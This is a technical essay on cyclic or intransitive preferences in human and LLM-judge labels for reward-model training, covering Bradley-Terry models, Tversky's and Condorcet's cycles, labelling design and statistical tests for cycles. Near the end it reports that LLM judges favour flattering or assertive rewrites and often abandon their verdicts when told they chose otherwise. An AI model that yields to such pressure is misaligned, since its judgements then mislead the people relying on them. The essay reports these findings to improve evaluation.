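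Negligible differences alone would produce ties. The car buyer's choices form a cycle because each step brings a visible benefit, which decides the choice in the same direction each time, while the cost builds up unnoticed.

Something similar could happen when a developer revises a response in small steps. Suppose each of ten revisions adds one useful sentence, and each new version beats the previous one 55% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, these results imply that the last version beats the original 88% of the time. If readers who see the two together find the last version bloated and prefer the original 70% of the time, the cycle sum is 2.85. A developer who compared only neighbouring versions would not detect the cycle.

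Tversky thought people overlook their own cycles for the same reason. Someone who has chosen B over A and then C over B usually has C by then and never compares it with A. Even someone who does go back to A can explain the switch as a change of mind.

### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a formula for how limited attention affects a label:

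$$\text{log odds}=\text{default}+\text{attention}\times\text{true difference}.$$

The true difference is the gap in value that the annotator would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that measures how strongly this gap affects the choice. The default is whatever pushes the choice one way regardless of the gap, such as the order of the responses or a more familiar format. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather only as much information as is worth the effort, so attention is lower where checking takes more effort. Xing uses the formula as a simplification that the theory suggests but does not strictly imply.

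If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the log odds are the true differences multiplied by a constant, and Bradley-Terry fits. It also fits if the default is a difference between two fixed bonuses, like the length bonus discussed earlier. When attention varies between pairs, the log odds for A over B and B over C generally no longer sum to the log odds for A over C.

In Xing's example, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, there is no default, and attention is 0.4 for A against B, 2 for B against C and 0.2 for A against C. The log odds are then 0.4, 2 and 0.4, so A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. From the first two rates, Bradley-Terry would predict that A beats C 92% of the time. The cycle sum is 2.0, but the better response still wins every majority because attention can shrink a true difference but cannot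 reverse it. Uneven attention can therefore make the data inconsistent with any set of scores, but it cannot create a majority cycle without a default.

Adding a default preference for smoother text can complete the cycle. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are still 2, 1 and 0, but B reads more smoothly than A, and C more smoothly than B, with each step adding 0.5 to the log odds of the smoother response. Annotators give the one-point gaps in value an attention weight of only 0.2, but give the two-point gap between A and C a weight of 0.8, perhaps because C contains an error that is hard to miss. B then beats A and C beats B 57% of the time each, but A beats C 65% of the time. This is similar to the accuracy and clarity example, except that the cycle comes from limited attention rather than a deliberate rule.

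An even split is also hard to interpret under this formula. Annotators may split 50/50 because two responses are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that almost nobody finds. Bradley-Terry gives the two responses equal scores in both cases. More labels for the pair would not help, because they make the estimate of the total on the right-hand side more precise but do not separate it into its parts.

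As evidence that attention varies, Xing uses a dataset of 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences are known. The number corresponding to attention ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. When the bars differed by one step, the participant with the lowest value would choose correctly 61% of the time, and the participant with the highest 94%. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. A default would produce this effect, but people may also look longer at an option they have begun to favour.

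The sixfold range partly reflects eyesight and effort, and it is a difference between people, whereas the formula needs a difference between pairs. But annotators in a labelling project usually judge different pairs, so differences between annotators can become differences between pairs. Bars are also much simpler than text. Xing also reports cyclic inconsistency in Chatbot Arena votes, but notes that pooling votes over many prompts and voters could have caused it.

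### Consistent people who disagree

The last cause needs no unusual rule, no inattention and no mistakes. Suppose three annotators each have a firm ranking of the same three responses:

- Annotator 1 ranks them A, B, C.
- Annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A.
- Annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B.

The group prefers A to B (annotators 1 and 3), B to C (annotators 1 and 2) and C to A (annotators 2 and 3), each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described such cycles in 1785. If a large population divides equally among the three annotators' rankings, each majority is 67% and the cycle sum is 2.08.

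The table of ambiguous readings contains the same pattern. If each annotator assumes a different reading and picks the response that is better under it, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two votes to one. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to that of the regretful annotator, who considered all three readings and gave extra weight to the largest gap.

Some kinds of disagreement cannot produce a cycle. If annotators differ only in how long they like a response to be, and each prefers whichever is closer to their ideal length, majority preferences form a ranking, apart from ties. With a short, a medium and a long response, nobody would rank the medium one last, whereas in the Condorcet example each response is ranked last by someone. Disagreement of that kind usually requires at least two independent sources, such as length and tone.

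In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculate how often Condorcet cycles should occur if each annotator has a complete ranking without ties, drawn independently of the others. They consider two ways of drawing the rankings. Under impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Under the Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight.

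In both cases, with three or more annotators and $n$ responses, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches 100% exponentially fast as responses are added. For the Luce model, the weights must also stay between fixed limits, and the constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, any longer majority cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

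A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so if every ranking is equally likely (impartial culture), about 6.7 of those groups should be cyclic on average. With 100 responses, 33 non-overlapping groups alone give an 85% chance of at least one cycle. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of large populations, about 6% of the ways to divide people among the six rankings of three responses led to a cycle.

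Liu and colleagues assume impartial culture, under which every pair of responses splits a large population exactly 50/50, so there are no majorities to form a cycle. The cycles appear because a small panel of annotators turns those ties into majorities by chance. For a large population, their assumptions therefore do not support their conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

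The same is true of the Luce model. If two responses have weights $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, an annotator ranks A above B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so scores fit the population perfectly and cycles again come from small panels. If A has twice the weight of B, 67% of people prefer it, but B still wins the majority 26% of the time in a panel of three, and well under 0.1% of the time in a panel of 101. If the weights stay between fixed limits, adding responses also makes more of them nearly equal in quality, so chance majorities become more common.

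The theorem therefore describes a realistic risk for someone who collects three votes on each pair among many similar responses and treats each majority as a fact. It is little evidence of how often a large population really has cyclic preferences. That depends partly on whether people divide into groups with different priorities, as in the Condorcet example, and neither way of drawing rankings includes such groups. Shared standards, such as a dislike of factual errors, should make cycles rarer than under impartial culture, while distinct groups could make them more common. Liu and colleagues note that labellers in practice usually rank only a few responses.

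### Are individual people intransitive?

Tversky tested his theory with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble after that raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by $0.25, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as shaded areas on a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. He expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better chance when they were far apart.

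Tversky started with 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who had shown roughly this pattern in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six had majority cycles, all in the predicted direction, and he found the violations of weak stochastic transitivity statistically significant for five. One student chose each gamble over the next in the series between 75% and 85% of the time, yet chose the last over the first 85% of the time.

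Selecting participants in this way is legitimate for showing that cycles can happen, which was Tversky's stated aim, but it doesn't show how common they are. The choice of gambles also affected how many people met the selection criterion. Among 36 new students who took only a preliminary session, 13 met it with the original gambles, but only six did when the differences in the chance of winning were twice as large.

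Tversky's second experiment was closer to annotation. Students chose which of two college applicants to admit, based on scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen of 36 students passed a selection stage, and Tversky built sets of applicants to match the threshold each had shown. About 31% of the groups of three applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20% expected if the students had transitive preferences but chose inconsistently. The instructions had said that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might be unreliable, which comes close to recommending the rule Tversky was looking for. In interviews afterwards, none of the students said they had realised that their choices formed cycles. One first called the cycles a mistake, but said the rule was a reasonable way to choose after Tversky explained it.

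*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that majority cycles in one person's repeated choices do not prove that the person is intransitive. In its example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. Her classroom changes with the day, and so does her ranking of the three places. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her ranking on any given day is transitive. Her daily rankings combine into a Condorcet cycle, just as the three annotators' rankings did.

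They therefore use a different test. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A; at most two of the three can hold. So the probabilities of those three choices cannot add up to more than 2, however often a person's ranking changes. The professor's add up to exactly 2, so she passes. A stable cycle in which each choice has a probability of 90% adds up to 2.7 and fails. People who have no majority cycle can also fail. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time, chooses C over A 30% of the time, which brings the total to 2.1.

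This test found a significant violation for only one of the eight students in Tversky's data. The student with the 75% to 85% preferences slightly exceeded the limit in six places. For example, the choices that would form one cycle occurred in 45%, 85% and 85% of trials, which adds up to 2.15. With 20 trials per pair, excesses like these could easily be due to chance.

Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong reference distribution in his statistical tests, and that with the right one only one of his majority-cycle results was significant. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues again favoured Tversky, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider rankings that change over time as a possible explanation.

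They also ran a new experiment with 18 students who were not preselected. The students chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation; a set of gambles all worth the same on average; and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Of the 54 results, two were significant violations, fewer than the 2.7 that a 5% error rate would produce on average. However, both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so that student may well have had a real cycle. In other data they reanalysed, four of 12 birds showed significant violations, but none of five people did.

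### When different causes give the same percentages

Passing this test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. An annotator with a fixed cycle who slips on a third of the choices produces the same 67% on each pair as the professor. To tell the two apart, one has to look at which labels the same person gives together:

| What produces 67% on each pair | How often one person's three labels from one sitting form a cycle |
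|---|---|
| Three equal groups, each with its own fixed ranking | never |
| One person whose ranking changes between sittings | never |
| One person whose ranking changes at random between choices | a third of the time |
| One person with a fixed cycle who slips on a third of choices | a third of the time |

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) uses this kind of distinction to criticize Regenwetter and colleagues. They assume that a person draws a new ranking for every choice, as in the third row. Birnbaum prefers to assume that people keep the same preferences throughout a block of trials and sometimes choose by mistake. Under his assumption, researchers can repeat a choice within the block to find out how often mistakes happen, and use the combinations of choices to tell whether the underlying preferences form a cycle. The labels alone cannot distinguish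 the last two rows, because in both, every choice is an independent draw with the same probability.

Looking at combinations of choices has its own difficulties, because someone has to decide which choices belong to the same block and the number of combinations grows quickly. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which only 120 are consistent with a ranking.

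Birnbaum disagrees with Regenwetter and colleagues more about method than about how common cycles are. In three new tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. Most followed patterns that his own transitive model predicts. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article, reports that several attempts to repeat Tversky's gamble experiment did not reproduce his pattern. It also concludes that transitive models could explain the results of the experiments that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden designed around regret theory in 1991.

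Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, come closer to Tversky's view. They fitted a simplified additive difference model to individual data from six replications of his gambles. The model fitted most people's choices very well, and many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways it predicted. Attribute-by-attribute comparison can therefore account for the choices, including many majority cycles. But the model can produce either transitive or intransitive preferences, depending on its settings, and a person whose ranking changes between choices can also produce a majority cycle, so the good fit does not establish that the underlying preferences were intransitive.

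Stable cycles in a single person therefore seem possible but uncommon, at least for simple gambles. They could be more common in judgements of AI responses, because text has many more than two attributes and, by Tversky's theorem, the conditions for consistency are stricter with three or more. They could also be rarer, because Tversky had to space his gambles carefully to produce cycles, and nobody spaces the responses in a training set that way.

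Every row of the table gives a Bradley-Terry model the same pooled percentages, with a cycle sum of 2.08, so no set of scores can fit them. The cause still matters for deciding whether a cycle is an error to remove or a disagreement to keep. Most preference datasets don't contain enough information to identify the cause, because they have one label per pair and don't have the same annotator judge all three pairs.

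## Collecting comparisons so that context effects can be seen

A cycle can appear only where the compared pairs form a loop, so a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot show a cycle among responses, however many people label it. Comparisons that link $m$ responses through $E$ different pairs contain $E-m+1$ independent loops, which is 0 for a single pair. The Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed link 32 language models through 74 pairs, which gives 43 independent loops, but these loops connect whole models rather than responses to one prompt.

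With ordinary data, developers can only look for something close to a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset, locates intransitivity in clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and responses. Such clusters are hard to interpret because a small change to a prompt can change which response is better.

### Comparing every pair in a set

The direct solution is to take three or more responses to one prompt and compare each with all the others. The cost grows quickly:

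| Responses | Pairs | Independent loops | Labels at 20 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 200 |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 900 |

Five responses form 10 pairs, so collecting 20 labels per pair takes 200 labels for a single prompt. Even then, the margin of error for a pair that splits evenly is about 22 percentage points. Comparing the five in a ring (A with B, B with C, and so on back to A) halves the number of labels but gives one loop instead of six. Sets of three need more labels per loop than sets of five (60 against 33), but the same total number of labels covers more prompts.

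Sometimes two comparisons are enough to rule out a cycle. If B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can complete one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, treats such sets of three as untestable. Skipping the third pair in these sets saves labels if the aim is only to count cycles in single votes, but estimating a cycle sum still takes all three pairs. Leaving these sets out of the total raises the reported cycle rate. A judge who decides by coin flip produces cycles in 25% of all sets of three, but in 50% of those where the first two results leave a cycle possible.

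The developer also has to decide whether one annotator should judge the whole set. Doing so makes it possible to see cycles in a single person's answers, which most preference data don't allow. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) used this design for ways of dividing a budget among several issues. One participant preferred a 25/50/25 split to 42/32/26, and 42/32/26 to 25/32/43, but 25/32/43 to 25/50/25. Of 76 participants, 69 had no cycle in any group of comparisons. Budget splits are much easier to compare than essays, so this rate may not carry over to text. Annotators may also remember their earlier answers and try to stay consistent. Mixing the pairs with other prompts should reduce this risk and weaken any decoy effect that carries over from one screen to the next.

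### Random partners and both orders

To measure a decoy effect on the choice between A and B, the developer has to vary at random what else annotators see. For example, half the annotators could first compare A with a botched version of A, and the other half B with a botched version of B. Both halves would then compare A with B. If A's share differs between the halves by more than chance would explain, the earlier comparison caused the difference. Huber and colleagues used the same between-groups design with beers. Without random assignment, the annotators who saw a particular decoy may differ from the others in other ways.

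*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on LLM judges that ranked three responses at a time. The test kept A and B in the same positions and replaced the third response, C, with D. When the third response came last, replacing it reversed the judge's ranking of A and B in 10.5% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.1% for Llama 3 70B. When it came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary instability, and repeating the test with the same third response would show how many.

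Random pairing is less efficient for finding the best response because it uses labels on lopsided comparisons. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) describes a compromise for comparing publication venues. The survey pairs venues at random in the first round, to avoid possible bias from prior information, and then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. A pure knockout tournament among 20 venues has only 19 matches and therefore contains no loops. But this survey also requires each participant to compare every venue at least three times, which takes at least 30 pairs for 20 venues and leaves at least 11 independent loops.

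Showing each pair in both orders requires no extra judgments if half the annotators see each order. The direction of the order effect is hard to predict. Earlier work on preference labels found that annotators favour the response they see first, but Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, presented responses one after the other, as text or as audio, and found that people rated the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

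The dataset should record which order each annotator saw, because pooling votes from both orders does not fully remove the bias. Suppose A would win 70% of the time without an order effect, and coming first adds 1.0 to an option's log odds of winning. A then wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 46% when it comes second. Averaging those percentages gives 66%, but averaging the log odds and converting the result back to a percentage gives the correct 70%.

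### Repeating pairs

As Birnbaum pointed out, repeating a choice shows how often people make mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". That difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance in a sample this small.

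To see what 68% means, suppose that a person picks a given response with probability $p$ each time, independently. Two choices then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 when $p$ is 80%. This ignores ties and differences between pairs, but it gives a useful benchmark. Someone with a firm ranking of A, B, C who picks the better response 80% of the time in every pair will produce a cycle in

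$$0.8\times0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.2\times0.8=16\%$$

of sets of three. Without repeats, a developer could mistake that 16% for intransitive preferences.

The best interval between repeats depends on what they are meant to measure. Repeats within a sitting mainly measure slips, although annotators may remember their earlier answer. Repeats several days apart also capture changes of mind. Hiring more annotators makes the average more precise but doesn't show whether any individual is stable, so it can't replace repeats. Broukhim and colleagues found that the reliability of text ratings rose from 0.24 with one rater to 0.74 with about nine, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

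### Allowing ties

Without a tie option, an annotator who sees no difference between two responses still has to pick one. In the memory study, participants judged the two responses "about the same" in 18% of comparisons (148 of the 821 that remained after quality checks). Of the Arena votes that Xing used, 31% were ties.

Forced choices can create cycles that are not in anyone's preferences. An annotator may be unable to tell A from B or B from C, but always notice that A is better than C. With a tie option, the annotator records two ties and one preference. Without one, the annotator has to guess on the first two pairs. A quarter of the time, the guesses favour B over A and C over B, which form a cycle with the preference for A over C.

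If annotators can choose a tie, the analyst has to decide how to treat ties. When Xing counted Arena ties as half a win for each model instead of dropping them, the evidence for cycles weakened. A separate "cannot judge" option also makes sense, because a tie suggests that the difference is small, whereas an annotator who cannot follow a proof may be looking at one correct answer and one that is badly wrong. But annotators can use either option to skip difficult comparisons, which may be the ones the developer most needs.

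Adding a tie option doesn't guarantee that judges will use it. Tripathi and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of responses that followed a prompt's formatting instructions equally well, and asked only about those instructions. The judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, depending on the model. When the same models scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

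### Pairs, rankings or separate ratings

Rankings are an efficient way to collect comparisons, since one ranking of five responses supplies all 10 pairs. But a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so an annotator whose rule produces one has to break it somewhere to complete the task, and the data will not show where.

Rankings can still reveal cycles that come from disagreement between people. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, compares five raters' orderings of four designs per prompt and checks the majority preferences for cycles before training begins. Each rater's order is consistent, so any cycle comes from combining the orders (a Condorcet cycle). Collecting both rankings and separate pairwise comparisons of the same responses would help identify what causes a cycle. A cycle that appears only in the pairwise comparisons probably comes from how people compare two responses,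 not from disagreement about which are best.

Separate ratings, where the annotator sees one response at a time, also force an order, apart from ties. They are attractive mainly because they avoid the side-by-side effects that Hsee found with dinnerware. Tripathi and colleagues tested this on four open LLM judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 7.

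Separate scores may resist distraction partly because they are too coarse to register small differences, but a further test suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues compared responses that followed three formatting instructions with responses that broke one, two or all three. Making the faulty responses more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise judgements, especially when those responses broke only one or two instructions, but it hardly affected separate scores.

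They also measured intransitivity in pairwise verdicts on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, while varying the order of the responses. The rate was 10.8% for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. Their definition covers every case where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, so it would also count a tie between A and C. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Scoring each response separately would guarantee a rate of zero, even if the scores were wrong.

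The evidence from human experts favours pairwise comparison over rubric scoring. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers prompted a model to produce outputs at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer then either compared all three pairs or scored each output with a detailed rubric. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores. They were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgement instead of 4.73. At 1.92 minutes each, the 200 labels for five responses would still take 6.4 hours.

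Much of this advantage may come from length, because the outputs intended to be better were also longer. In 300 follow-up comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which output was longer and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the pairwise advantage over chance. Removing that share from the main result would lower 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's figure. This calculation does not adjust the rubric scores for length, and in legal work some of the extra length may reflect real quality.

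Annotators also tend to agree more when they compare pairs than when they rate items separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and agreement was higher for pairs in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. But agreement alone doesn't show which method is better, because annotators who all favour the longer response also agree with each other. Developers who want to detect cycles need pairs anyway. If they also collect separate ratings for some of the same responses, they can find where seeing responses side by side changes the judgment.

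### Recording response times

Response times might help distinguish an even split between equally good responses from one where nobody noticed an important difference. In the tilted-bar data that Xing reanalysed, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still so little that a developer would need to average over many trials.

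For text, a quick decision could mean that the difference was obvious or that the annotator barely read the responses. If most annotators decide quickly but split evenly, they may have missed something in the responses. Reading time also depends on length, and annotators speed up with practice. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rating text became considerably faster over 20 trials while their ratings stayed stable. Response times are most useful after adjusting for length, annotator and position in the session. They are easy to record, since the labelling software only has to save a timestamp.

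### Labels made up on the spot

The designs above assume that annotators have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue, particularly for judgements about values. They distinguish non-attitudes, where someone answers without an opinion, from constructed preferences, where someone forms an opinion during the task from whatever stands out. A constructed preference still carries some information. They accept that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible, but they object to treating non-attitudes the same way.

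An experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, seems to support their concern. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. On four trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant, who had chosen between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" after the swap, although it contained factual errors.

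The participants had made their choices before the swap, and Wu did not test whether they would choose the same way again, so the experiment does not show that 91% of labels are meaningless. The page also showed only one response, so participants had to remember the text to notice the swap. Their written reasons drew on the swapped response in 21% of the trials, matched the response originally chosen in 34.5%, and were too vague to attribute to either in another 35.5%. The experiment shows that a written justification is poor evidence that a label reflects a considered preference. A form that asks for reasons should keep both responses on the screen and mark the chosen one.

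LLM judges have a related weakness. Wu had 15 models choose a response and explain why, then told them matter-of-factly that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the models had not explained their choice, acceptance rose significantly for four of the 15, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the message instead said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91%. Developers should therefore collect each verdict in a fresh conversation that does not mention earlier choices or anyone's opinion.

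Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks: repeating an item in a later session, rewording it without changing its meaning, changing the order, and asking about related items that involve the same value. They applied versions of the first two to existing rating datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, 19.9% of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person on near-identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of ratings on reworded prompts differed by more than 30 points.

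These scores come from a slider, so some of the variation may come from how people use the scale. Someone with no fixed idea of what 50 means could still choose consistently between two responses. The checks also cannot detect differences between annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but in their own way. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups for this.

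Removing annotators for inconsistency is risky. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict annotators instead of careful ones.

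All these checks add to the cost of labeling, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small subset of repeated items can be informative. The same applies to sets of three responses. For example, 50 prompts with three responses each and 20 labels per pair would need 3,000 labels, adding 3% to a dataset of 100,000. It is not yet known how small such a subset can be and still improve the data, or whether filtering or reweighting annotators based on the results produces better reward models.

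## Testing a dataset for cycles

Suppose a developer has set aside some prompts with several responses each and collected labels on every pair. To test these labels for cycles, the developer first counts how many sets of three responses form a cycle. This is the easiest step, but its result is also the easiest to misread. The developer then works out how many cycles noise alone would produce, and finally measures how far the log odds are from any that one score per response could produce.

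### Counting cyclic triples

A cyclic triple is a set of three responses whose labels form a cycle. With one label per pair and no ties, there is no need to inspect every triple, because the win totals are enough. In a consistent triple, one response beats the other two. In a cyclic triple, each response wins once. The number of consistent triples is therefore the number of ways to pick a winner and two responses it beat. If response $i$ won $w_i$ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among $n$ responses is

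$$d=\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}-\sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

Five responses contain ten triples. If the responses won 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons, the number of transitive triples is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9, which leaves one cyclic triple. The best response beat all the others, the worst lost to all the others, and the three in the middle formed the cycle.

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistence. They divided $d$ by the largest number of cyclic triples that $n$ responses can contain and subtracted the result from 1. That maximum is $(n^3-n)/24$ for odd $n$ and $(n^3-4n)/24$ for even $n$. Preferences with no cycles score 1, and those with the maximum number of cyclic triples score 0. Five responses can contain at most five cyclic triples, so the example scores 0.8.

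That is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who flips a coin for every pair gets an average coefficient of 0.75 with three responses, 0.5 with five and 0.25 with ten. Coefficients for sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared without adjustment. Coin flips also produce a perfect ranking of five responses 12% of the time, so one consistent set is weak evidence that an annotator has a ranking in mind.

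### How many cycles noise produces

Coin-flip labels make 25% of triples cyclic. A rate well below 25% shows that the labels are not pure noise, but the remaining cycles may still be due to chance.

In the earlier example with win rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, where Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the chance of a cycle with one label per pair is

$$0.7\times0.7\times0.155+0.3\times0.3\times0.845=15.2\%.$$

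The next table keeps the first two pairs at 70% and varies the third, as before:

| A beats C | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | The reverse cycle | Cyclic triples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29.40% | 3.60% | 33.0% |
| 60% | 19.60% | 5.40% | 25.0% |
| 75% | 12.25% | 6.75% | 19.0% |
| 84.5% | 7.60% | 7.60% | 15.2% |
| 95% | 2.45% | 8.55% | 11.0% |

The total number of cycles is a poor guide on its own. At 60% it equals the coin-flip rate, even though the majorities form a clear ranking. No scores fit the probabilities at 95%, yet that row has fewer cycles than the one where scores fit exactly.

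The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley-Terry both directions are equally common, and in general the ratio between them is $e$ raised to the cycle sum. In the 60% row, 19.6 divided by 5.4 is 3.6, which is $e^{1.29}$. To use this ratio, a developer needs many labels on the same three responses, or responses with fixed roles across prompts, such as a short, a medium and a long version. If "A" is whichever response came first in the file, the direction of a cycle is arbitrary.

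Collecting more labels per pair makes accidental cycles rarer. In the 84.5% row, taking the majority of three labels per pair reduces the cycle rate from 15.2% to 8.3%, and the majority of nine reduces it to about 1.5%. A dataset with three labels per pair will therefore look more consistent than one with a single label per pair, even if the annotators are identical.

Some datasets look consistent because their labels come from rankings or vote totals, which cannot produce a cycle. The human labels in *LFQA-HP-1M* come overwhelmingly from SHP-2, a collection of discussions on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. The preferred comment always has the higher score, so these labels cannot contain a cycle, whatever the voters thought. *LFQA-HP-1M* has 1.3 million pairs for 300,000 questions, but for most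 of the dataset the result of a test for cycles is known in advance.

### Splitting the log odds into scores and cycles

Counting treats a pair that splits 51/49 like one that splits 95/5. With enough labels to estimate win rates, a developer can work with the log odds instead. The standard tool is the Hodge decomposition, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues brought to ranking problems in 2011. Write $\ell_{ij}$ for the log odds that response $i$ beats response $j$, and $\rho_{ij}$ for the share of all labels that fall on that pair. The first step is to find the scores that come closest to the data, by minimising

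$$\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}\big(\ell_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)\big)^2.$$

The differences between these scores are the score-like part of the log odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The weighted squares of the two parts add up to the weighted squares of the original log odds, so the cyclic share can be defined as the cyclic part's fraction of that total. It is 0% when scores fit perfectly and 100% when the data contain only cycles.

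With three responses and equal numbers of labels, the cyclic part is the cycle sum divided equally among the three pairs. In the 60% row, the log odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C, so the cycle sum is 1.29 and each pair gets 0.43. Subtracting 0.43 from the first two and adding it to the last leaves 0.42, 0.42 and 0.84, where the first two now sum to the third. The cyclic share is 35%.

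| A beats C | Cycle sum | Cyclic share | Labels per pair to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.10 | 92% | 24 |
| 60% | 1.29 | 35% | 65 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 4.5% | 330 |
| 84.5% | 0 | 0% | – |
| 95% | −1.25 | 5.2% | 150 |

The last column shows roughly how many labels each pair needs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant cycle sum from that triple alone. Twenty labels per pair are far too few for all but the clearest majority cycle.

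Pooling prompts makes cycles much easier to detect. The subset suggested earlier has 50 prompts, with three responses each and 20 labels per pair. If every prompt had a cycle sum of 1.29, a test that combines the evidence from all 50 would almost certainly detect it. If the cycle sums were 0.60, the test would detect them about two-thirds of the time. After a detection, the developer would know that the data contains cyclic structure, but not which prompts it comes from.

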